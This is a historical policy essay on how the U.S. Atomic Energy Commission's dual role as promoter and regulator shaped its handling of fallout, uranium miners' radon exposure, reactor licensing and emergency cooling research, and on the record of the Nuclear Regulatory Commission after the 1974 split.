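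Congress ordered a study in 1982, and the institute's director presented the finished report to the Senate fifteen years later (Klausner, 1997). The researchers used fallout measurements and weather records to estimate how much iodine each test had deposited in each county. They then estimated thyroid doses by modeling how much iodine had reached the milk supply and how much milk people of different ages drank. The institute's staff separately multiplied these doses by the cancer risk per unit of radiation, taken largely from studies of children exposed to x-rays.

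They estimated that the fallout would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers, with a central estimate of 49,000. The range is wide because the deposits and individual diets are uncertain, and because iodine inside the body may do less damage than the same dose of x-rays. An expert panel opposed mass screening because it found no evidence that screening would improve survival. About nine in ten people with radiation-linked thyroid cancer live more than 30 years after diagnosis, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *panel rejects screening for thyroid cancer*.

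No one has been able to detect these cancers in the statistics. Klausner said in CancerNetwork's *children run greatest cancer risk nuclear tests* that children of the period would have developed some 500,000 thyroid cancers anyway, and that attempts to match cancer rates with high exposures had failed. If the central estimate is right, the AEC's tests caused tens of thousands of cancers, but no one could identify any of them as an accident.

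### The uranium mines

In 1948 the AEC offered a guaranteed price for uranium ore, and prospectors rushed to the Colorado Plateau. Several thousand miners, many of them Navajo, went to work there. Underground uranium mines fill with radon, a radioactive gas whose decay products stick to dust and lodge in the lungs. Doctors had known since 1879 that miners in the mountains along what is now the German-Czech border were dying of lung cancer in large numbers.

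In the 1990s, a presidential committee called ACHRE investigated the American mines. ACHRE's *The Uranium Miners* says that Merril Eisenbud, who had helped set up the AEC's health and safety laboratory in New York, reported on the hazard in 1948. He and his office wanted the AEC to put health requirements into its contracts with mine operators. Headquarters refused, saying the law gave the AEC no authority over mine safety. When the New York office persisted, the AEC moved uranium buying to Washington. Eisenbud recalled that the New York director and many of his staff quit over the move.

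The AEC had some legal basis for arguing that it couldn't regulate privately owned mines. The 1946 Act let the agency regulate uranium only "after removal from its place of deposit in nature," and the AEC bought processed concentrate from mills instead of ore from mines. In *Begay v. United States*, a lawsuit by Navajo miners and their families, Judge Copple (1984) accepted that these mines were outside the AEC's authority. ACHRE replied that the AEC, as the sole buyer, could have required ventilation in its contracts and could have asked Congress to clarify the law.

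The AEC's New York office had already insisted on exposure limits for beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs, although the agency's legal authority was as doubtful as it was for uranium mines and the disease was as poorly understood. Nobody fell ill from exposure after the limits took effect. ACHRE thought the essential difference was that beryllium made people sick quickly and got into the newspapers, while lung cancer took more than a decade to appear. During the same arms race, the same agency controlled the hazard whose victims the public could see, which is very close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of divided effort would predict.

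### A health agency without power

The Public Health Service, which was separate from the AEC, began studying the mines in 1949. By January 1951 its staff had told the AEC that radon levels were probably high enough to injure miners and that ventilation could fix the problem. The staff had no right to enter private mines, so to get in they promised the owners not to alarm the miners. Copple found that officials feared many miners would quit, interrupting "badly needed production of uranium." ACHRE found no federal attempt to warn the miners before a 1959 pamphlet, which did not include the size of the risk.

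According to the secret transcript of a 1956 AEC meeting, a staff doctor said the tentative plan was to "sit tight" and let the states act. Eisenbud answered that if the price the AEC paid didn't cover ventilation, it should change the price. Two years later, the surgeon general warned that about 1,500 men in some 300 mines worked in poorly controlled conditions. Copple found that radiation in some mines during the 1950s was more than a thousand times the level the Public Health Service recommended.

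Ownership helped in one group of mines. The AEC had leased some of its own land to mine operators, and in 1959 it arranged inspections there and closed sections of mines until the operators fixed them. Radon levels fell sharply within ten months. As owner, the AEC could halt work without a new law, but it had waited a decade to do so.

By 1960 the Public Health Service had found at least four and a half times as many lung cancers as expected among white miners, the group for which it had comparison data. The first enforceable federal standard for mines supplying the government did not come until 1967, when Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz used a 1936 law on government contracts to limit radon's decay products in the air to 0.3 working levels. His department had considered rules as early as 1962 but waited for advice from the Federal Radiation Council. In July 1967 the president approved the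 council's standard, which allowed roughly three times as much exposure as Wirtz's.

By 1990, 410 of the 4,100 miners in the main study group had died of lung cancer. About 75 such deaths would have been expected.

### Compensation

Judge Copple thought the miners' situation called for redress, but he ruled that they could not sue the government over policy decisions. The Christian Science Monitor's *In short (2)* reported that by 1982 more than 500 people were also claiming that the Nevada tests had harmed their families. After appeals courts dismissed the radiation suits, Congress set up a compensation program instead, according to the Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*.

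The 1990 Act offered $100,000 to uranium miners with lung cancer or certain other lung diseases. They had to document how much radon they had breathed, which was especially hard for Navajo miners, who often had no such records. People who had lived downwind of the tests could receive up to $50,000.

The program lapsed in June 2024, and Congress revived it in July 2025. Eligible downwinders now get $100,000, and coverage of uranium workers runs through 1990 instead of 1971, according to TCHealth's *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. The changes also cover people exposed to waste from the wartime bomb project. Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* (2025) reported a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the changes would add $49.5 billion in budget authority between 2025 and 2029. New claims must arrive by the end of 2027,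 and Stone (2025) objects that such deadlines leave survivors wondering whether Congress will renew the program again. The AEC would have had to pay for ventilating the mines from its own budget, but none of the compensation came out of that budget.

### Gofman, Tamplin and the radiation limits

President Eisenhower created the Federal Radiation Council in 1959 to advise him on radiation and guide other agencies. The AEC lost some influence over radiation limits but kept a say in them, because its chairman sat on the council. The secretary of health, education and welfare chaired the council, and the secretary of defense was also a member. The council had no inspectors and could not punish anyone.

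The federal guideline for the public allowed an average of 170 millirems of radiation a year from artificial sources other than medicine. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory, argued that this would add up to about 5 rems over 30 years. If each rem raised cancer rates by 2 percent, they calculated, rates would rise by 10 percent. The United States had about 320,000 cancer deaths a year, so that would mean 32,000 more deaths annually. They wanted the limit cut by at least a factor of ten.

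The AEC replied that nuclear power exposed the public to only a tiny fraction of 170 millirems. This was true, but it also suggested that a lower limit would cost little. Gofman and Tamplin had assumed that harm rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, and scientists still argue about whether this holds at low doses. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee called the limit unnecessarily high and estimated that exposure at that level would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. Gofman and Tamplin's estimate was probably much too large, but they were right that the limit was too high.

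Tamplin lost most of his research staff, and Gofman left the laboratory in 1973 after losing support for his work. They called this retaliation, which the AEC denied. Whatever the motive, two of the best-informed critics of the AEC's safety policy depended on the AEC for their research funding. Secrecy played little part, because they had made their case at a public conference.

In December 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency took over the council's work and the AEC's power to set general limits on radiation in the environment. The AEC still enforced the limits at the plants it licensed.

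### How much the arms race explains

The AEC's best defense is that it was working in an emergency. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began in 1950. Christensen accepted that the government needed a test site close to its laboratories and that the war threatened its test site in the Pacific. An independent regulator would probably have lost an argument with President Truman about whether to test in Nevada, but it might have won smaller ones about warning herders or keeping children off fresh milk, because those precautions would not have stopped any tests.

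The national security argument is much weaker for the mines. ACHRE found no evidence that officials relied on it when they decided not to act. In 1960 a Colorado official reportedly said that a proposed radon standard would force 98 percent of the state's mines to suspend work, but the Public Health Service had shown that ventilation was relatively cheap. The fear of losing miners did contribute to the silence about cancer. That fear reflected the pressure to produce that any promoter feels, though the arms race made it stronger.

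Scientific uncertainty is a better excuse for the early years than for the later ones. Until 1951, the calculated doses to miners' lungs seemed too small to cause cancer. Then two researchers, one of them at the AEC, showed that radon's decay products contributed more to the dose than the gas itself, and the estimated doses rose 76-fold. The excess of lung cancers among American miners did not become apparent until 1959, but their doses were high, and such doses had already caused lung cancer in European miners. Even James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, told Congress in 1967 that the agency could probably have moved faster.

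The AEC also tried to keep people from discussing what was already known. Wilhelm Hueper, a researcher at the National Cancer Institute, planned to tell Colorado doctors in 1952 about lung cancer among the European miners. By his account, the AEC's medical director had him ordered to delete the figures, and he declined to attend. An AEC representative had called such references "not in the public interest." Reports of the miners' lung cancer had been in print since 1879, so deleting the figures could not have kept anything secret from the Soviet Union.

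## The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and licensor of power reactors

In 1954 Congress gave the AEC the job of both promoting and licensing power stations that private companies would own. The arms race explains less of what followed than it did for the bomb tests, because no power station was as urgent as a weapons test. Still, American officials also wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in civilian reactors.

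### The 1954 Act and the licensing system

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors if the AEC licensed them. In the same law, Congress told the AEC both "to encourage widespread participation" in peaceful uses of the atom and to write rules protecting the public from radiation.

Companies were slow to respond, as Walker recounts in *Containing the Atom* (1992), because profits looked distant and an accident could ruin them. The AEC offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, to subsidize some of theirs and to lend them nuclear fuel without charge for seven years. Democrats on the Joint Committee still thought this too slow. In 1956 the House only narrowly defeated their bill ordering the AEC to build six power reactors itself. (Walker was a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's licensing. He writes that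 it placed no restrictions on him, and his judgments of the AEC are often harsh.)

A company needed a construction permit first and an operating license later. The AEC's regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviewed each application. The ACRS was a panel of up to 15 outside experts, some from laboratories that the AEC funded, and it could advise against a reactor but not stop it. Gross (1976) notes in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* that the AEC rarely refused a permit or license and that companies had already spent heavily on land, equipment and design by the time the public got a hearing.

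At first the regulatory staff answered to the AEC's general manager, who also ran the divisions that promoted nuclear power. In 1961 the AEC gave regulation its own director, Harold Price, who reported directly to the five commissioners. This took the general manager out of licensing decisions, but the same commissioners still made the final decisions on both regulation and development, as Gross points out. Price's staff had no laboratories and depended on the reactor developers for safety research. He also had no authority over the safety of reactors the AEC owned.

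### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, a type that turns common uranium into plutonium and can make more fuel than it uses. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

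The AEC had reason to worry about breeders. Its small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test in November 1955. Designers want a reactor's chain reaction to slow as the fuel gets hotter, but in some tests the reaction in the Idaho reactor had sped up, and scientists had not clearly established why.

On June 6, 1956, the ACRS wrote to the general manager that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It called for a larger research program but could not say whether even that would answer the questions in time to meet the company's schedule. Its most cautious members wanted a full-scale prototype built at a remote site first.

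Mazuzan and Walker describe how the AEC handled the letter. On June 28 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he would attend, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the ACRS's conclusions to the subcommittee to argue for more research money. The AEC then refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan. It sent the Joint Committee a copy marked confidential, which the committee sent back.

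The officials had a reasonable argument for keeping the ACRS's advice private. Experts may write more frankly when their advice won't be published, and the staff often resolved the ACRS's objections by changing permit conditions. But people in Detroit and Toledo heard about the doubts only because Murray went against his colleagues and disclosed them.

On August 1 three commissioners voted for the permit and Murray voted against. Harold Vance, one of the three, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might "delay a very important program." He insisted on calling the permit "conditional," and the AEC left the split vote out of its press release. About a week earlier the House had voted down the six-reactor bill. The AEC had opposed the bill, arguing that private industry would do the job better, so it badly needed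 private industry to build something.

The decision was less reckless than it sounds, because the company had promised many of the tests that the ACRS wanted and would still need an operating license. The ACRS chairman later told his colleagues that he did not think the commissioners had gone against the committee's advice.

Two leaders of the Joint Committee, Senator Clinton Anderson and Representative Chet Holifield, responded by proposing to separate the AEC's regulators from its promoters. In 1957 Congress settled for making the ACRS's reports on reactors public and requiring hearings. It did not separate the regulators from the promoters until 1974, in a law whose history *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) covers.

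Three labor unions challenged the permit. They cared about safety, but they also wanted the government rather than private utilities to develop atomic power. An appeals court ruled for them in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed 7–2 in 1961, holding that the AEC could leave its final finding on safety until the operating license. Justice William Douglas dissented. He thought that once a company had spent millions on a reactor, no agency would want to be responsible for it going unused.

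The Fermi reactor had been producing electricity for about two months when part of its fuel melted on October 5, 1966. The operator shut it down after he saw abnormal temperatures and radiation alarms sounded inside the reactor building. Two of the 103 fuel assemblies had partly melted. After months of probing, engineers found that two pieces of zirconium metal had broken loose and blocked the flow of sodium. The company had installed the pieces to limit the damage if fuel melted, and they did not appear on its construction drawings.

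No sodium leaked, and the accident did not seriously threaten the public. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the ACRS, had predicted in 1956 that fast reactors would bring surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail." He was right, and so were the AEC staff who had thought the reactor could survive them without hurting anyone outside.

### WASH-740 and the Price-Anderson Act

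Companies also wanted insurance. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, but manufacturers doubted that this was enough. The Joint Committee asked how bad an accident could be, and the AEC passed the question to its Brookhaven National Laboratory.

Brookhaven finished its study, WASH-740, in March 1957. In the worst case its scientists could imagine, a reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts released much of its radioactivity in very unfavorable conditions. They estimated that this would cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. They guessed that the odds of a major accident were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year.

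The AEC published these figures, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act later that year with little debate. The act added $500 million of government coverage and capped total liability at $560 million, or 8 percent of the worst-case damage. Walker calls the $500 million a rather arbitrary figure, suggested by James Ramey, then the Joint Committee's staff director. Victims of a larger accident would have to ask Congress for more. The cap subsidized the industry, but the act also provided money that a bankrupt utility could not have paid.

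The program covered only plants licensed by August 1967. At a 1964 hearing on a small change to the law, Holifield casually asked the AEC to update WASH-740 before requesting an extension. Some AEC officials hoped that newer safety equipment would lower the estimates. But companies were now planning much larger reactors, which would contain more radioactive material, and Brookhaven again assumed that the safety equipment failed. It also assumed a large hole in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. One estimate was 45,000 deaths. Others were $17 billion in property damage and a contaminated area the size of Pennsylvania.

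Both high and low damage estimates posed a problem for the AEC. High figures like these would help the coal industry, which was campaigning against nuclear power. But if Brookhaven assumed that the containment worked, its estimate of the damage outside the plant would be so small that Congress might question the need for the Price-Anderson Act.

Low odds would have softened the figures, but nobody could calculate them. The AEC hired the Planning Research Corporation, which studied about 1,500 reactor-years of American experience. Its experts were 95 percent certain that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year. This matches a standard calculation for something that has never happened. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe is

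(1 − *p*)^1500,

which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. The limit therefore reflected how little experience there was, and the firm itself believed the true risk was smaller. With 100 reactors, a risk of 1 in 500 would mean a catastrophe every five years on average. The AEC's more hopeful experts thought it might be one in a billion, which would mean one every ten million years. The operating record was compatible with both.

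Clifford Beck, the regulatory official in charge of updating the 1957 study, showed drafts to a committee of industry experts, who urged the AEC to give Congress only a few bland phrases. Commissioner John Palfrey wanted to publish the update. He argued that the AEC would otherwise be asking large populations to accept a risk that the manufacturers would not take on themselves, but he later gave way. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study, but he gave no numbers.

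The AEC then hid the work behind the letter. Ramey, now a commissioner, persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention it. When an anti-nuclear activist asked Palfrey for the study, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated." That was technically true, since nobody had finished the drafts. The AEC released them in 1973, after critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

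In the spring of 1965 the AEC had also reached an unwritten agreement with the coal lobby. Its officials would stop criticizing coal plants for air pollution and the lobby would stop attacking reactors on safety, so the public lost a source of warnings about both.

Walker concludes that the AEC's commitment to developing nuclear power compromised the integrity of its regulation. He also thinks engineers missed little, because the update mainly showed that a large reactor would do more harm than a small one if every safeguard failed. Officials had good reason to fear that newspapers would print "45,000 deaths" without explaining the assumptions. But they showed the drafts to the industry and withheld them from people who lived near reactors, which is hard to excuse as a way of preventing panic.

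Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act for ten years. In 1966 it arranged for reactor owners to waive their main legal defenses after a serious accident, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

### Calvert Cliffs

The National Environmental Policy Act took effect in 1970 and required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions, including, for power stations, the discharge of warm cooling water into rivers and bays. The AEC required companies to submit environmental statements, but its licensing boards did not always have to consider them. The AEC accepted other agencies' judgments on water quality. In cases where it had announced a hearing before March 4, 1971, it refused to consider any environmental issue except radiation.

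Opponents of two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the AEC and won in July 1971. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the National Environmental Policy Act made "a mockery of the Act." He told the agency to make its own assessment of each plant's costs and benefits, at a pace "faster than a funeral procession." The ruling affected 83 reactors. Price, the AEC's director of regulation, hoped to limit the delays to six months if he could add 60 people to his staff.

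The AEC had published its rule, so secrecy played no part in this case. Its lawyers had warned that it might lose. It defended the rule by arguing that the country was short of electricity and needed reactors licensed without delay. Some regions did face shortages, but lawsuits caused little of the delay. Gross cites a Federal Power Commission survey of 28 nuclear plants due to open in 1973, in which legal challenges accounted for 9 plant-months of delay and poor labor productivity for 84.

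Walker compares the AEC with the Army Corps of Engineers, which had an even clearer interest in construction but complied with the law much more willingly. The AEC's narrow reading of the law was therefore partly its own choice. That choice also worked against its goal of promoting nuclear power, because it probably caused longer delays than prompt compliance would have.

The AEC's new rules required companies to analyze the environmental effects of possible accidents, but exempted accidents worse than a plant's design allowed for, on the grounds that they were too unlikely. Brookhaven had studied this kind of accident in WASH-740.

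### How emergency core cooling works

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because it contains radioactive fission products. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. An emergency core cooling system sprays or floods the core with water to prevent this.

Emergency cooling has to work quickly. The fuel sits in thin zirconium tubes, and hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction releases more heat, along with hydrogen, which can burn or explode. It also makes the tubes brittle. If they shatter before the emergency water arrives, the core may collapse into a mass that the water cannot flow through.

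Until 1966 the AEC relied on the containment to keep radioactivity in even if a core melted. That year the ACRS realized that the containment might fail in a meltdown at one of the larger new plants. It drafted a letter to Seaborg calling for better emergency cooling and for designs that could survive a melted core. The commissioners asked the ACRS not to send the letter, which they feared "might lead to misunderstanding by the public," and set up a task force instead. Besides its chairman, the task force had six members from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded.

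The task force acknowledged in 1967 that a meltdown could breach the containment, though it thought existing emergency cooling systems would prevent one. The AEC published the task force's report, but did not hint at its contents in the press release and removed the number that would have made it easier to order.

### Milton Shaw and the safety research

After 1966, public safety depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested in a real accident. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, was responsible both for the cooling tests and for developing the next breeder reactor, which the commissioners and the Joint Committee treated as a top priority.

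When the White House held down his budget, Shaw moved money to the breeder. Spending on safety research for light-water reactors, the water-cooled kind that utilities were buying, fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The regulatory staff needed the results of this research for licensing but could not overrule him. His division also ignored requests from the staff and the ACRS to study designs that could survive a meltdown. Shaw had to divide a fixed budget between building a new reactor, which would be a visible achievement, and studying accidents that might never happen. This is close to the situation in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

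The most important experiment was the loss-of-fluid test, or LOFT. Engineers in Idaho would deliberately break a pipe in a small reactor to see whether the emergency system cooled the core. In 1967 they expected to begin tests with nuclear fuel in 1971. By early 1970 the expected date was late 1974, and the first test with fuel took place in 1978.

Promotion was only part of the reason. Phillips Petroleum, the contractor, managed the project poorly. The AEC had also redesigned the experiment in 1967 to focus on emergency cooling, and Shaw insisted on quality standards that slowed construction. Manufacturers also wanted less of this research because they believed their designs were already safe.

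### The failed tests and the interim rules

In late 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four small preliminary tests. They heated a model core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break, and pumped in emergency water. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

The model was crude. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. It had a single cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, which gave the water other routes to the core. The tests showed that the engineers' methods for predicting how a full-sized system would behave had missed something important, but they did not show that such a system would fail.

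Other scientists were testing the fuel tubes at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Manufacturers claimed the tubes would hold as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F. The Oak Ridge team found that they became seriously brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

The AEC told neither the public nor the Joint Committee about these results. Two committee members heard of the problem while visiting Idaho, and Seaborg then hurriedly wrote to the committee. *The Washington Post* reported the failed tests on its front page on May 26, 1971. Stephen Hanauer, who led the AEC's internal review, had learned that eight of the twelve researchers on the supporting tests would soon lose their jobs unless more money arrived. The laboratory had taken the test model apart to build a better one and could not afford to put it back together.

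The AEC issued interim rules on June 19. Fuel tubes had to stay below 2,300°F in an accident, and manufacturers had to assume that the first quarter to third of the emergency water would never reach the core. Some plants faced cuts in peak power of 2 to 8 percent. The AEC imposed these costly rules before Hanauer's group had finished its work. Congressional hearings were to open three days after the rules were issued, and the AEC wanted to reassure its licensing boards. Walker judges that it acted so quickly mainly for political reasons.

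The rules reassured few people. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had begun to oppose reactor licenses, called the temperature limit too high. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, privately told the AEC that his staff doubted whether the limit would always keep the tubes from becoming brittle. In December the licensing board for the Indian Point II reactor, north of New York City, announced that it had too little information about emergency cooling to grant a license.

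### The core cooling hearings

The AEC held public hearings on the interim rules from January 1972 to July 1973, and critics of nuclear power could cross-examine the witnesses. Under questioning, scientists from Oak Ridge and Idaho, whose work the AEC paid for, disagreed with its position that the rules were conservative enough. They particularly doubted the computer programs that manufacturers used to predict how a core would behave. Until then, they had mostly expressed their doubts inside the organization.

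In December 1973 the AEC adopted stricter final rules, which lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F. Earlier that year its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had taken safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw had resigned. So the AEC corrected itself while it was still both promoter and regulator, but only after a newspaper published the test results and one of its own licensing boards balked.

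It was reasonable for the AEC's engineers to trust the emergency cooling systems. In the LOFT tests that began in 1978, emergency water cooled the core better than they had predicted. But neither they nor their critics could have known this in 1971, partly because the AEC had let the research fall behind.

### The case for the AEC

The AEC did impose demanding safety requirements. Its regulators turned down reactors near earthquake faults at Bodega Head and Malibu in California and resisted plans to build them in big cities. After 1966 they persuaded owners to install stronger emergency cooling in plants already under construction. A General Electric manager complained that manufacturers now had to design safety systems instead of power plants. The Joint Committee would have been impatient with an independent regulator too.

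Nobody has shown that any member of the public died in a commercial reactor accident in these years. This is only modest evidence in the AEC's favor, because few reactors had run for long and the early ones were small. The Planning Research Corporation could not put the risk below 1 in 500 for the same reason.

In the deadliest American reactor accident of the period, an explosion in January 1961 killed the three operators of an experimental Army reactor at the AEC's testing station in Idaho. The reactor had never needed a license because it belonged to the government.

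## The 1974 split and the record of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its licensing work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote nuclear power. The NRC has regulated the industry for more than fifty years, so its record is good evidence of how much separating regulation from promotion achieves. Its leaders also had legal protection from the president, a protection the Trump administration set out to end in 2025.

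### Schlesinger's attempt at reform

By the summer of 1971 the AEC was losing the public's trust over emergency cooling, radiation limits and its defeat in the Calvert Cliffs case. According to a short history from the NRC, the AEC had also embarrassed itself in 1970 by announcing that it would bury reactor waste in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, before thoroughly studying the geology. The state geologist objected, his doubts proved well founded, and the plan collapsed in 1972. A student who watched a scientist from one of the AEC's laboratories debate a critic said afterward, "we can't believe him. He works for the government."

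James Schlesinger, a White House budget official, became AEC chairman that summer. He and his colleagues angered the utilities by deciding not to appeal the Calvert Cliffs ruling. In October he told an industry meeting in Bal Harbour, Florida, not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles," and said its role was mainly that of a referee.

The speech was less of a break with the past than it sounds. A longer extract in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8* shows that Schlesinger still thought the AEC should "vigorously" develop new technology until it was ready for commercial use. He also argued that the industry would gain in the long run if the public trusted the referee.

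Schlesinger's reforms had mixed results. Some environmentalists liked him, but opponents contested more and more plant licenses, and the core cooling hearings kept the AEC's safety research in the news. He could change the agency's tone, but he and his fellow commissioners still had to develop reactors as well as license them.

### How the oil shock helped to split the AEC

President Nixon's first plan for reorganizing the government's energy work, in 1971, would have left the AEC's two roles together. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill, describes how the plan changed. In June 1973 Nixon proposed an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which would combine the AEC's laboratories with federal research on coal and other fuels, and a separate commission to license reactors. The Arab oil embargo began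 that October, and on November 7 Nixon asked Congress on national television to consider the ERDA proposal on its own so that it could pass quickly.

The committee hoped that ERDA's research would let the country supply its own energy as early as 1984. It described the separation of the regulators as a response to "growing criticism" of the AEC's conflicting roles. But according to the NRC's history, Nixon also wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. So people who wanted more reactors and people who distrusted them could support the same bill. This probably helps explain why Congress separated the two roles in 1974, after refusing to in 1957.

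### What the Act separated

President Ford signed Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) on October 11, 1974. The act transferred to ERDA all AEC functions that it did not assign elsewhere. ERDA also took over the AEC divisions responsible for nuclear weapons and naval reactors. Wellock and Boyle note that both new agencies opened on January 19, 1975, and that ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy (DOE) in October 1977.

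| Work of the AEC | From January 1975 | From October 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing private power reactors | NRC | NRC |
| Developing new reactors | ERDA | DOE |
| Making nuclear weapons | ERDA | DOE |
| Developing naval reactors | ERDA | DOE |

The Act gave the NRC no authority over the weapons plants. ERDA took them over from the Atomic Energy Commission and, like the Commission, supervised itself. Its assistant administrators for national security and for environment and safety both reported to the same head. The Senate committee's worry about conflicting roles applied to these plants at least as much as to private power stations.

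The NRC did receive authority over some government reactors, under a clause that became important again fifty years later. The clause required the energy agency to get an NRC license for any new demonstration reactor it built to show that a design was suitable for commercial use.

Five commissioners led the NRC, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Most of the staff came from the AEC's regulatory division.

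### Browns Ferry and the Rasmussen report

The NRC was two months old when a technician at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. Engineers had relied on backup systems, but a single fire could destroy the cables for several of them at once.

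This is weak evidence about the NRC, since the AEC had licensed the plant. But the plant belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, so it shows that the American government was willing to put some of its own reactors under an outside regulator. The NRC issued detailed fire protection rules in 1980.

The NRC also inherited an optimistic safety study from the AEC, which had hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the odds of a severe accident. His team traced how combinations of failures could lead to one. In its final report, in October 1975, the team rated the risk of nuclear power as very small compared with fires, dam failures, air crashes and other hazards. Critics inside and outside the NRC objected that the study might have missed some routes to an accident and that its data did not support the report's summary.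 In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary. This was a clear improvement on the AEC, which had hidden its update of WASH-740 for eight years.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. The emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators misread the situation and cut it to a trickle. About half the core melted.

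The containment held. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) expected the radiation to have almost no effect on physical health. One projection put the expected number of extra cancer deaths at 0.7, which gives about an even chance of none (e^−0.7 ≈ 0.5). The worst effect on health was severe but brief mental stress.

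The Kemeny Commission blamed the operators' training, the plant's owner, the manufacturer and the NRC. The commission cited a similar incident at another plant, where operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had then urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it still had not done so when the accident happened thirteen months later.

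The NRC had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, as the AEC had done throughout the dispute over emergency cooling. Both agencies assumed that a plant that could survive such a break could also survive smaller leaks. But a large break happens so fast that safety equipment has to respond automatically. A small leak gives operators time to intervene, and their mistakes can make the accident worse.

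### What the Kemeny Commission said about promotion

Kemeny and his colleagues wrote that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The findings quote a serving commissioner, who thought the NRC was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry." The evidence included several habits:

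- The NRC was reluctant to apply new safety standards to plants that already had licenses.
- Once officials labeled a problem "generic," meaning that it affected many plants, they could license each plant without solving it.
- Inspectors relied heavily on the companies' own records and seldom imposed fines.

This suggests that formally separating two agencies does little, at least at first, to change the attitudes of their staff. I don't think promotion explains the whole failure, though, and neither did the commission. Much of its criticism concerned poor communication, weak management and a belief that good equipment mattered more than good operators. A regulator with no sympathy for the industry could have made the same mistakes. The commission also thought the volume of regulations had become a danger, because companies equated compliance with safety.

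The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency. President Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power, especially in emergencies.

### The NRC after 1979

After the accident the NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year. It tightened the training and testing of operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and set up an office to study malfunctions across the industry. The industry created its own institute to inspect plants and share lessons among them. No American power reactor has had a core meltdown since. The NRC deserves only part of the credit, because owners had just seen an accident destroy a new reactor and had their own reasons to be careful.

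The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, but 27 years after the split it was still reluctant to impose a large and certain cost to prevent an uncertain accident. In late 2001 its staff suspected dangerous cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year, but their managers let it run until February. Workers then discovered that acid from the cooling water had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost of closing early.

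### The complaint that the NRC blocks useful technology

Supporters of nuclear power have the opposite complaint, that the NRC is too cautious. Congress will blame the NRC if a reactor melts down, but if the NRC's caution leads a utility to burn coal instead of building a reactor, the people who die from the air pollution won't know to blame the agency. The model of divided effort applies here with the rewards reversed, because regulators get credit for avoiding accidents and almost none for allowing useful plants.

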